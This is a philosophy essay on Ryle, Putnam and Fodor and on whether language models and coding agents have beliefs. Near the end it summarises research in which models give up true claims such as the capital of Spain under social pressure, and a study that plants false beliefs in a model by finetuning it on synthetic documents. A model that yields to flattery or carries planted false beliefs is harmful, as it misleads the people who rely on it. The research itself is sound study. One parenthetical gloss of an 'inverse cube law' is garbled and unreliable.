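# Ryle, Putnam and Fodor on what a mental state is, and whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions

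## What did Ryle, Putnam and Fodor each take a mental state to be?

The philosophers Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) and Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave three of the best-known twentieth-century accounts of what a mental state is. Ryle treated believing something as a pattern of tendencies to act, speak and think in certain ways. Putnam held that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Fodor, who had been Putnam's student, held that believing something is a relation between a thinker and a sentence in an inner language. All three died before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, but philosophers who ask whether such systems believe or intend anything still work largely with ideas that these three introduced or refined.

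We usually explain what someone did by mentioning what she believed and wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Mary, who walked to the refrigerator because she believed that there was orange juice in it and wanted to drink some. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell's work of 1918 and 1919. They are mental states directed at something that can be true or false. We report them in the form "X believes that p", "X desires that p" or "X intends that p", where "p" stands for a sentence that gives the state's content.

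Different attitudes can have the same content. Mary may believe that there is juice in the refrigerator, want there to be, or intend to put some there. If the refrigerator is empty, her belief is false, while her desire is unsatisfied. Unlike a desire, an intention settles what she is going to do. She can want both to fetch the juice and to stay on the sofa, but she cannot sensibly intend both at once. So evidence that a system has beliefs is not by itself evidence that it has intentions.

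### The three accounts

Ryle wrote against René Descartes's dualism, the view that a person has a body in space that anyone can observe and a mind outside space that only its owner can observe. Putnam rejected two later theories: the identity theory, the view that every type of mental state is a type of brain state, and behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Fodor also opposed behaviourism, and he defended, against Ryle, explaining intelligent behaviour by rules that a person applies without being aware of them.

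In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) called the dualist picture "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and traced it to a category mistake, the error of assigning a thing to the wrong logical type. He explained belief in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to act or react in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is brittle because it would shatter if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will say so without hesitation, object when others deny it, skate warily and picture possible disasters. No finite list of such responses fully describes the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* stresses that the responses include inferring and imagining as well as visible behaviour, which is one reason why scholars dispute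 the common description of Ryle as a behaviourist. Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, giving long division as an example, but denied that "Jones believes the earth is round" reports a hidden event behind what Jones says and does.

Putnam developed his view over several papers between 1960 and 1967. The first compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computing device that follows a table of rules. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, points out that Putnam was not yet a functionalist in that paper, since he doubted that human mental states form a closed enough causal system for such a theory. Putnam dated his functionalism to "The Mental Life of Some Machines", a 1962 lecture published in 1967. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". This paper,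 his best-known statement of the view, also dates from 1967 and was reprinted in a later collection. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, outputs and other states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, describes pain as a state that tissue damage tends to cause, and that tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and movements away from the source of the damage. Block compares mental terms with "carburettor", which applies to anything that mixes petrol and air and passes the mixture on, whatever its metal or shape. An octopus and a human could therefore both be in pain despite their very different brains, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realisability. Pain is not a propositional attitude, but Putnam meant the account to cover belief too. In the 1962 lecture he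 wrote that knowing for certain that someone has a particular belief involves knowing something about that person's functional organisation.

In *The language of thought*, Fodor (1975) revived William of Ockham's fourteenth-century idea that thinking takes place in a mental language, now often called Mentalese. Its sentences consist of reusable parts, and the meaning of each sentence depends on the parts and their arrangement. In later books, Fodor held that a thinker believes that p if and only if there is some inner representation S such that the thinker stands in the belief relation to S, and S means that p. Philosophers often say that S is then in the thinker's "belief box", and they picture a desire box and an intention box beside it. Each box stands for a functional role, not a place in the head, so Fodor's theory takes over Putnam's idea and adds that what plays the role has the structure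 of a sentence. Thinking is then a causal sequence of such representations, as when "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" together bring about "Moby Dick is a mammal". Fodor restricted the theory to beliefs that play a part in someone's reasoning or action, so it does not require an inner sentence for every belief. Most people, for example, believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered the matter.

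### Functionalism and the computational theory of mind

Putnam's comparison with machines and Fodor's inner sentences make it easy to confuse functionalism with the computational theory of mind. Functionalism is a claim about what makes a mental state the state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that this depends on the state's role in a cognitive system, not on its internal constitution. The computational theory of mind is a claim about what kind of process thinking is, namely computation, usually over inner representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses the term "computational theory of mind" for Fodor's combination of views, on which mental processes operate on representations according to their form, much as a computer operates on strings of symbols.

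Neither claim entails the other. A functionalist can hold that a belief is whatever plays the belief role, and that the causal links in human beings are chemical processes, not computations. Conversely, someone can accept that the brain computes but think that a pain is a pain because of the living tissue in which the computation happens.

The history helps explain the confusion. Putnam's first version of functionalism left open how mental states are related to one another, and he allowed that a description of human functional organisation might be "something quite different and more complicated" than a table of rules for a Turing machine. In *The nature of mental states* he defined functional organisation by such a table, with probabilities added. Piccinini finds no argument for the change, and observes that Putnam's case against the identity theory and behaviourism does not use it. Putnam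 did remark that everything is a probabilistic machine of this sort under some description, but this proves little, because a computer can simulate a hurricane to some degree of accuracy and it does not follow that the hurricane is computing. In 2000 Fodor conceded that it had been common to confuse the two claims, and cited an article of his own from 1968 as an example.

Language models and pocket calculators both compute, so a functionalist can't conclude that a language model has beliefs just because it computes. They have to ask what states its computation produces and what roles those states play.

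### How a language model and an agent work

A language model is a neural network, a computing system that learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a further function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which hold whatever the model has learned permanently and, in ordinary use, stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the temporary values that the units compute for a particular input, so they are the natural place to look for anything like a passing thought, if a language model has any.

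The model handles text as a series of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list from layer to layer in the light of the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for instance, the revision can link "it" to "class". At the end the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

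The vertical bar means "given". After "To be or not to", a trained model gives a high probability to "be". To write a longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run it over a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, the developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample requests with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

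Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot believe anything. They are right that the inference fails. It leaves out posttraining, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Its failure does not show that any model has beliefs. Researchers have to study a trained model to find out what it does and by what internal means.

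In AI, an agent now commonly means a language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input as text. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

### A coding agent and a missing function

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to deal with a failing test, a short program that checks whether other code works. The agent runs the test, and the error message shows that the test calls a function named parse_date, which the code never defines. The agent reports that the test fails because the function is missing. It then writes the function and runs the test again.

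Most programmers would readily say that the agent believes the function is missing and intends to write it. This description is useful because anyone who accepts it after reading the report can predict what the agent will do next. Whether it is literally true depends on which account of belief and intention is correct and whether this agent meets it. Someone who denies that the agent believes anything may have a demanding theory of belief, or may accept a less demanding one and think the agent falls short of it.

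There is also some doubt about what "it" refers to. The weights did not change when the error message arrived, and at that moment the same weights may be serving thousands of other people whose code does define parse_date. If anything has the belief, the best candidate is this run of the system, with its activations, accumulated text and perhaps tools.

Before agreeing with the programmers, Ryle would want to know whether the agent is also disposed to object if someone insists that the function exists, to avoid relying on the function elsewhere, and to drop the claim once the function is in place. Putnam would ask whether the agent has states that relate to the error message, to one another and to the new code as a human programmer's belief and intention do, whatever hardware realises them. Fodor would look for an inner representation that means that the function is missing and has parts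 that can recur in other representations. He would also want to know whether it plays the role of a belief while another representation, of writing the function, plays the role of an intention.

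## Is it a category mistake to say that an AI system believes something?

Studying the coding agent seems like a way to find out whether it believes the function is missing. One objection is that "the agent believes that the function is missing" is a category mistake, like "the number two is green", so no discovery about the agent could make it true.

### Ryle's argument

Ryle explained what a category mistake is with the example of a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge. His hosts show him the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and he then asks where the University is. They have to explain that the University is the way the institutions he has seen fit together, not another institution he has yet to see. His mistake was to put "the University" on the same list as "the Bodleian Library". Similarly, someone watching cricket for the first time might pick out the bowlers, batsmen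 and fielders and ask whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly how keenly the players do their jobs.

The visitor and the cricket spectator do not yet know how to use the words. Ryle was more interested in people who use a word competently every day but make mistakes when they reason about it in the abstract. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer, but if he thinks the Average Taxpayer is a fellow citizen, he will wonder why they never meet and come to think of him as "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere".

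Ryle thought dualists go wrong in the same way. They start from the truth that physics, chemistry and physiology alone cannot describe a person's thinking and purposeful action. They infer that a parallel vocabulary must describe a parallel thing, a mind made of different stuff from the body, in which non-mechanical causes have non-mechanical effects. Ryle traced this inference to Descartes's reaction to Galileo, whose mechanics seemed able to explain everything in space. Descartes could not accept that people are just complicated clockwork, so he concluded that words for mental life refer to a different kind of process, outside space. He then had to explain how such a process could move a tongue or a leg. Ryle thought this difficulty showed that Descartes still saw the mind as an invisible kind of machine.

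The argument allows that minds exist. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, or that she bought a pair of gloves, but not that she bought all three. Ryle thought that each half of "there are minds and there are bodies" is fine by itself, but that joining them makes the same mistake. He also rejected reducing minds to matter, because he thought that materialism and the opposite attempt to reduce matter to minds both answer an improper question.

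Ryle's examples of the University and the gloves illustrate his diagnosis but do not prove it. A dualist could reply that the mind is more like a professor the visitor has not met yet. Ryle accepted that he still had to prove his case, and he planned to do so by drawing absurd conclusions from dualism. One is that nobody has a good reason to believe that other people have minds, since if dualism is true, people can observe only their own.

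### Is a category mistake false or meaningless?

Ryle held that a category mistake is nonsense, and so neither true nor false. For example, "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake, unlike "Gilbert Ryle is in bed", which may be false. He also denied that there is a finite list of categories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him notes, so nobody can settle a doubtful case by consulting one.

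If a sentence is nonsense because it mixes categories, its negation is nonsense too. So people who use this view against AI cannot also say, as they usually want to, that the agent does *not* believe that the function is missing.

There are also reasons to doubt that category mistakes are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* points out that "The thing I am thinking about is green" makes sense if the speaker is thinking about a pen. If she starts thinking about the number two instead, the sentence becomes very odd to say but keeps its meaning. We can also easily understand the report that Jane dreamt that her toothbrush was pregnant.

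The philosopher Ofra Magidor defended a different explanation in her 2013 book, also called *Category Mistakes*. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, so it sounds odd if everyone knows that he never did. On Magidor's account, "the number two is green" similarly presupposes that the number has a colour. As this account predicts, the oddness survives in "the number two isn't green", but largely disappears in "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green", where the speaker supplies the missing assumption. The oddness can also depend on the audience. "The priest is pregnant" may sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but normal to people who know that some churches ordain women.

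"The agent believes that the function is missing" would then presuppose, roughly, that the agent is the kind of thing that can have beliefs. People who assume that no machine can have beliefs will find the sentence odd, and most programmers will not. Their reactions show what they assume about machines, but not whether machines can have beliefs.

### Ziff and Putnam on robots

Paul Ziff relied on this kind of oddness in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), where he argued that nobody could sensibly say that a robot feels tired. He wrote that only living things can have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism. He added that robots act as they are programmed to, so their makers could have a robot behave like a tired man when it lifts a feather and not when it lifts a ton. He also thought a robot could no more mean what it said than a phonograph record could.

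Putnam replied in "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964). He imagined a robot called Oscar whose inner states are related to one another in the same way as a human being's psychological states. He did not think that being programmed set Oscar apart, since someone might one day reprogram people too. He thought we could not work out whether Oscar is conscious from the rules of our language or from further facts about Oscar. We would have to decide, and Putnam favoured counting Oscar as conscious. He thought that refusing to do so because of what Oscar's body was made of was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

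Ziff and Putnam were discussing feelings and consciousness, and belief may require less. Putnam also stipulated that Oscar matches us psychologically. Nobody has shown that any language model does, so we still have a great deal to find out before the question becomes only a matter of decision. But Putnam's reply still weakens the appeal to ordinary usage. English speakers learned to talk about beliefs when people and animals were the only serious candidates, so their usage unsurprisingly doesn't settle whether machines can have them.

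### Shanahan on knowing facts and predicting words

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, Murray Shanahan explicitly accused people of a category mistake about AI. His claim is narrower than the view that all talk of AI beliefs is confused, though the paper is sometimes read that way.

Given the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", a language model will probably continue with "Burundi". Even if the model knows that "Burundi" is likely to come next, this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Shanahan calls it "a profound category mistake" to confuse the two. He compares this example to the nursery rhyme "Twinkle, twinkle, little star". A model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact *that twinkle twinkle little* for it to know.

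Shanahan is right that these are different things to know, but it does not follow that a model can only have the first kind of knowledge. To reach that conclusion, he also claims that the model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true, because the model has no access to anything outside the text to check them against. Someone could dispute this claim about what belief requires without making a category mistake.

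Shanahan writes of the larger system containing the model that "there is no category error here." He still denies that a simple question-answering program has beliefs, because it cannot revise them in light of evidence from the world. This denial is factual, so better engineering could change the answer. Shanahan accepts that belief talk becomes more compelling when a system consults outside sources, but he remains cautious because such talk developed among creatures who share a world and an evolutionary history. The coding agent goes further than the program he had in mind, since it runs the test to check its own work.

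In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a related charge against neuroscientists who say that the brain believes or decides things. They called this a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. On their view the person believes, not the brain, just as the car overtakes a lorry, not its engine. A similar objection applies to saying that a network's weights believe something, but it leaves open whether the whole agent does. Bennett and Hacker followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in reserving psychological terms for living human beings and whatever behaves like them. A coding agent behaves like a human programmer in some respects and not in others, so under their test, whether it has beliefs depends on how much likeness is enough.

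### "Just predicting the next token"

A blunter objection is that language models just predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare it to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton.

They also consider a sceptic who adds that prediction fully explains everything the system does. They argue that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the system understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the system understands nothing. But a sceptic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour neutrally, as producing suitable text, and arguing that prediction explains all of it and leaves nothing for beliefs to explain.

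*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a better answer to this sceptic. The sceptic's argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. We can often explain the same human action in terms of neurons or in terms of beliefs, and few people think that the first explanation refutes the second. The sceptic has to say why a language model is different. Also, "it was predicting the next token" fits any output, so it hardly helps anyone predict what a model will do. Suppose a model correctly says where a character will look for a toy that someone moved while she was away. If we explain its success by saying that it can keep track of other people's beliefs, we expect it to pass other tests of that ability, which it may fail.

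Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations sometimes compete. Developers train models on many human descriptions of experience, so we should expect the models to produce such descriptions whether or not they experience anything. The same explanation could apply when a model states that Paris is the capital of France. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the coding agent identifies the missing function in a program written yesterday.

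Other critics argue that belief requires something that language models lack, such as a body or a history of conversation with other speakers. These critics assume an answer to the question in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues raise this objection mainly about consciousness, where cognitive scientists disagree about whether a body is necessary, but it applies to belief as well.

They propose that we may ascribe beliefs to a language model if it meets the conditions of some plausible, undemanding account, such as Fodor's. They admit that such an account may be false or incomplete as a theory of human belief, but argue that a state that met its conditions would still belong to a genuine, if simpler, mental kind. A sceptic could accept that the model has such states and still refuse to call them beliefs. That disagreement would resemble the kind that Putnam thought only a decision could settle.

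In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) find no strong evidence that current systems have the intentionality that people attribute to them. Cappelen and Dever had pointed out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues respond that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that improved performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression is weak evidence. But asking for better evidence that a system has intentionality makes sense only if the claim could be true, so their scepticism does not support the view that it is a category mistake.

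### Turning the charge round

A follower of Ryle could bring the opposite charge. Suppose the agent reports the missing function, avoids calling it, writes it and then stops saying that it is missing. Someone who has watched all this and still asks where the belief is may be repeating the visitor's mistake, because on Ryle's dispositional account the belief is a pattern in what the agent does and would do.

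But the visitor was mistaken only because he had already seen everything that makes up the University. If his hosts had shown him only one college, he would have been right to ask for more. Similarly, one successful repair is weak evidence of a pattern that would also have to appear in other tasks and when the system is challenged.

The reversed charge also does not refute someone who searches the network for an inner state that causes the behaviour. Unlike a dualist, who posits a second, non-physical set of causes, a follower of Fodor proposes that a particular physical state represents the missing function and helps to produce the repair. That may be false, but it is the kind of claim researchers can test.

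### Which thing is the believer?

"The AI" in "The AI believes that the function is missing" might refer to the weights, a single conversation, the character the model plays, or the whole agent.

The weights are a poor candidate in this case because other users share them, but they are a more plausible one for lasting information. A model that answers "Burundi" in every conversation does so because of its weights, and people also have beliefs they are not currently thinking about. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but thinks it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was. Unlike an encyclopedia, the weights can generate answers to new questions, but only when a computer runs them, and then the running system gives the answer.

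A single conversation may not settle what the system "has in mind" either. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a user who asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking questions. If the user gives up and generates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never had one particular object in mind. A newer model that writes out intermediate steps can avoid this by writing the object down at the start, if the system keeps those steps in its input. The coding agent's text likewise includes the error message, so if the programmer generated its report again, it would very likely name the same function.

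Shanahan and colleagues concluded that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character, or as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation continues. As Freire and colleagues explain, this lets us describe the chatbot's humanlike talk without ascribing human properties it lacks. If the character claims to believe something, the belief is part of the role, just as jealousy is part of the role of Othello and the actor need not feel it.

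However, an actor needs beliefs of his own to play Othello, for instance about where the other actors are standing. Shanahan's view does not require a second believer behind the chatbot's character, so something other than an actor's beliefs must guide the performance. An agent's performance also has real effects, since a function it writes while playing a programmer still exists after the conversation ends. The role-play view is a good reason not to take a model's statements about itself at face value, but it does not show that nothing in the system represents the missing function.

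The whole agent, including its tools and accumulated text, is still the best candidate for what holds this belief. No part of it alone can run the test, receive the result and act on it, and Shanahan thought that belief requires this kind of contact with evidence. The belief would then begin when the error message arrives and end when the agent has written the function or the program discards the text.

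## If believing is a pattern of dispositions, do language models show the pattern?

On Ryle's account, whether the coding agent believes the function is missing depends on what it would say and do in many situations besides the one repair, including some that never arise.

### Ryle's skaters

Ryle's skater skates warily, draws inferences, gives warnings and shudders. These reactions have little in common, but Ryle wrote that they "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning that we have to mention thin ice to describe any of them.

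Ryle called a smoker's habit a "single-track" disposition because it shows itself in much the same way every time, when the smoker fills, lights and draws on his pipe. Belief is many-track, like the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, which Ryle used to explain the difference. Jane Austen had to show how her heroine acted, spoke, thought and felt in many situations, because no single type of reaction would have captured that kind of pride.

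So we can't test for a belief by asking one question. Ryle imagined a second skater who keeps insisting that the ice will bear, but stays near the edge and calls his children away from the middle, which shows that he has doubts. But one lapse doesn't prove that someone lacks a belief. Ryle classed "believe" as a tendency verb, and to say that someone tends to do something is only to say that it's a good bet he will. He noted that we call some beliefs obstinate and others wavering or intermittent.

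Ryle put "know" in a different class from "believe", because knowing something means being equipped to get it right. Many tests of language models count how many facts a model gets right, so they come closer to measuring knowledge in Ryle's sense than belief. A model that gave the same wrong answer in every context, and reasoned and acted accordingly, would do badly on such a test but fit his account of belief well.

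### Schwitzgebel's dispositions and Dennett's stance

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a present-day relative of Ryle's account. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She has behavioural dispositions to say so and to refuse to wear them, a conscious disposition to feel revolted when she sees a pair, and a cognitive disposition to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys some. All of these hold only if nothing interferes. She may, for instance, keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. On Schwitzgebel's view, having the belief is just having this pattern of dispositions, whatever kind of brain or mechanism supports it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them extraverted, but being an extravert consists in acting, thinking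 and feeling like one.

Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in the pattern, so he thinks a system with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer. Ryle also included feelings. On either account, a language model that felt nothing would lack part of what belief involves, however closely its behavior matched a believer's.

Interpretationism, which also descends from Ryle, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Its best-known defenders were Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who had been Ryle's student. In what Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can anticipate its next move by assuming that it wants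 to win and can see that her queen is undefended, even if she knows nothing about its program. Dennett held that a system is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. Davidson, who was more interested in how we understand speech, argued that we can't work out what a speaker means unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true and consistent with one another.

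Schwitzgebel points out that, on these views, a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who believes this. He adds that such an object is presumably physically impossible. Many philosophers still deny that the wood would have the belief, because they think the right behaviour is never enough for belief.

Interpretationists also have to avoid ascribing beliefs too easily, because any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and desires if we allow strange enough ones. For example, a chatbot that calls Barcelona the capital of Spain might believe that Madrid is the capital and want to mislead us. Interpretationists usually require that the ascribed beliefs predict what the system will do in new cases, as well as fit what it has already done.

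### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, and he thinks we will need to talk about what they believe in the meantime. He therefore defines "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that P, where P is any claim, if it meets five conditions:

- When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently answers that P, or something to the same effect.
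- It often says P, or something consistent with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P is true, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly draws that conclusion or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later.
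- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

The conditions are deliberately vague. Schwitzgebel thinks they only have to hold well enough for the purpose the ascription serves.

The coding agent meets the first condition if it names the missing function, parse_date, however the programmer words the question of why the test fails. To meet the second, it should mention that the function is missing when it summarises the code for a colleague. To meet the third, it shouldn't tell the colleague that parse_date already handles time zones. If a script for importing data also calls parse_date, the agent should conclude that the script will fail too. If the programmer insists that the function exists, the agent should maintain its claim or search the code again, and if the search finds the function in another file, it should accept that the programmer is right.

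Schwitzgebel wrote these conditions for systems that only produce text, but an agent also acts, so we can test it as we would test Ryle's skaters. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a nursing robot. If someone secretly moves the pills it looks after, the robot will go to the old drawer, and we naturally explain this by saying it believes the pills are still there. Similarly, if a colleague adds parse_date to the code while the agent is working, and the agent then writes a second copy, the obvious explanation is that it still believes the function is missing.

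The original story doesn't tell us whether the agent would do most of this.

### Keeping an answer under pressure

Schwitzgebel concluded that language models didn't generally meet his conditions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, its answer sometimes favored waffles, sometimes favored eggs and sometimes declined to choose. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt.

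These failures occurred in early-2025 models, which their developers have since replaced. Even then, Schwitzgebel made an exception for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. He thought models were very stable on such claims and drew suitable inferences from them.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested five claims of this kind on eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. The claims were that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation they put forward a false statement, let the model reject it, and then tried to change its answer. They appealed to friendship, raised doubts about whether a model can know anything, turned its earlier concessions against it and argued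 about the discussion itself. They offered no evidence against the particular claim. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

The researchers found ways to make models abandon true claims. Some of the October 2025 models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers argued that friends should trust each other. GPT-4o first agreed that its convictions were only statistical products of its training data, and later called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was fake. Some of the newer models held out longer and resisted kinds of pressure that had worked on the older ones, but the researchers concluded that the models did not reliably defend such claims.

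Friendship is not evidence about the capital of Spain, so a model that changes its answer because of it fails to meet Schwitzgebel's fifth condition in that conversation. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Sokol and colleagues were looking for conversations that would make a model give in, so their examples don't show how common such conversations are. If a model gives up a claim only under long and skilful pressure, its answers may still be stable enough to count as a tendency.

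Sokol and colleagues also ended each conversation once the model gave in, so they found out only that its words had changed, not whether anything else had. People sometimes agree with a friend just to end an argument, and we find out whether they meant it from what they do next. We could ask a model that has just agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain to plan a visit to the Spanish parliament, and see which city it chooses. Sokol and colleagues take their results only as evidence that these claims are not *core* beliefs for the models, meaning beliefs that support many others and resist challenge even when the believer can't answer it. They leave open whether models have more ordinary beliefs.

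### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Interpretationists care most about whether ascribing a belief helps us predict what a system will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher result.

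Each case had 16 different prompts. Some were questions about how likely something was, to be answered with a number, on a verbal scale or by multiple choice. Others called for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. A third group gave the model a rule for when to act, stated as a probability threshold, penalties for different mistakes or the terms of a bet. Many of these rules are equivalent. A bet that pays two dollars for every dollar staked is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third, so a model that follows its instructions should treat the bet like a threshold of 33%. If it puts the chance at 60% but refuses the bet, its answers are inconsistent.

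Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes that, say, the player is the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision they used the formula

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes to prompt j, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number αⱼ reflects how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and βⱼ reflects how sharply its answer depends on z. If βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. This restriction matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

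They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For each new case, they worked out z from the model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the others. One test predicted decisions from the probability answers, and another did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, they remained accurate for types of instruction, and even subject areas, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions.

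This is good evidence that capable models answer consistently when questions are reworded, and that their decisions fit their stated probabilities. An interpretationist should count it in favour of belief, but it can't be sufficient. A hospital program that calculated one risk score and compared it with various thresholds would pass the same test perfectly, and few people would say it believed a patient was ill. Ryle could explain why, since comparing a score with a threshold is close to a single-track disposition. The language models showed a much wider range, handling three unrelated subjects in ordinary prose. But for any one case, all 16 prompts were about how likely something was or what to do about it. They didn't test whether the model would raise the matter unasked, or keep its view when someone objected.

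### Giving a model a false belief

Ryle remarked that tricks can induce beliefs, just as they can induce loyalties. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to induce false beliefs in a language model and then tested how deep they went. One of the 24 false claims they used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first was a prompt asserting the falsehood, the one they judged most convincing of 20. The second altered the parts of the network associated with particular facts. For the third, they trained the model further on 40,000 documents that took the falsehood for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written by another model. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the falsehood in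 unrelated conversations.

The tests resemble the ones Ryle's account calls for. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the falsehood over four turns.

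Altering the network directly worked poorly throughout. With the other two methods, the model used most of the falsehoods in its work, even on tasks only indirectly related to them. When challenged, however, the model that had only read a prompt often abandoned the falsehood, whereas the one trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince its opponent. In a further test, having a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

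Someone who observed only the smart-oven code might credit both versions of the model with the same belief. Ryle and Schwitzgebel can tell them apart without looking inside, because the two versions are disposed to respond differently when someone objects. Slocum and colleagues also looked inside, using probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations.

The method worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it weakens with the square of the distance) used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. It's hard to say whether this model believes the law. Schwitzgebel would treat it as an in-between case, like a person who sincerely asserts something but regularly fails to act on it. Slocum and colleagues probably understate how common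 such cases are, because they used another model to grade the answers and left out any it found ambiguous.

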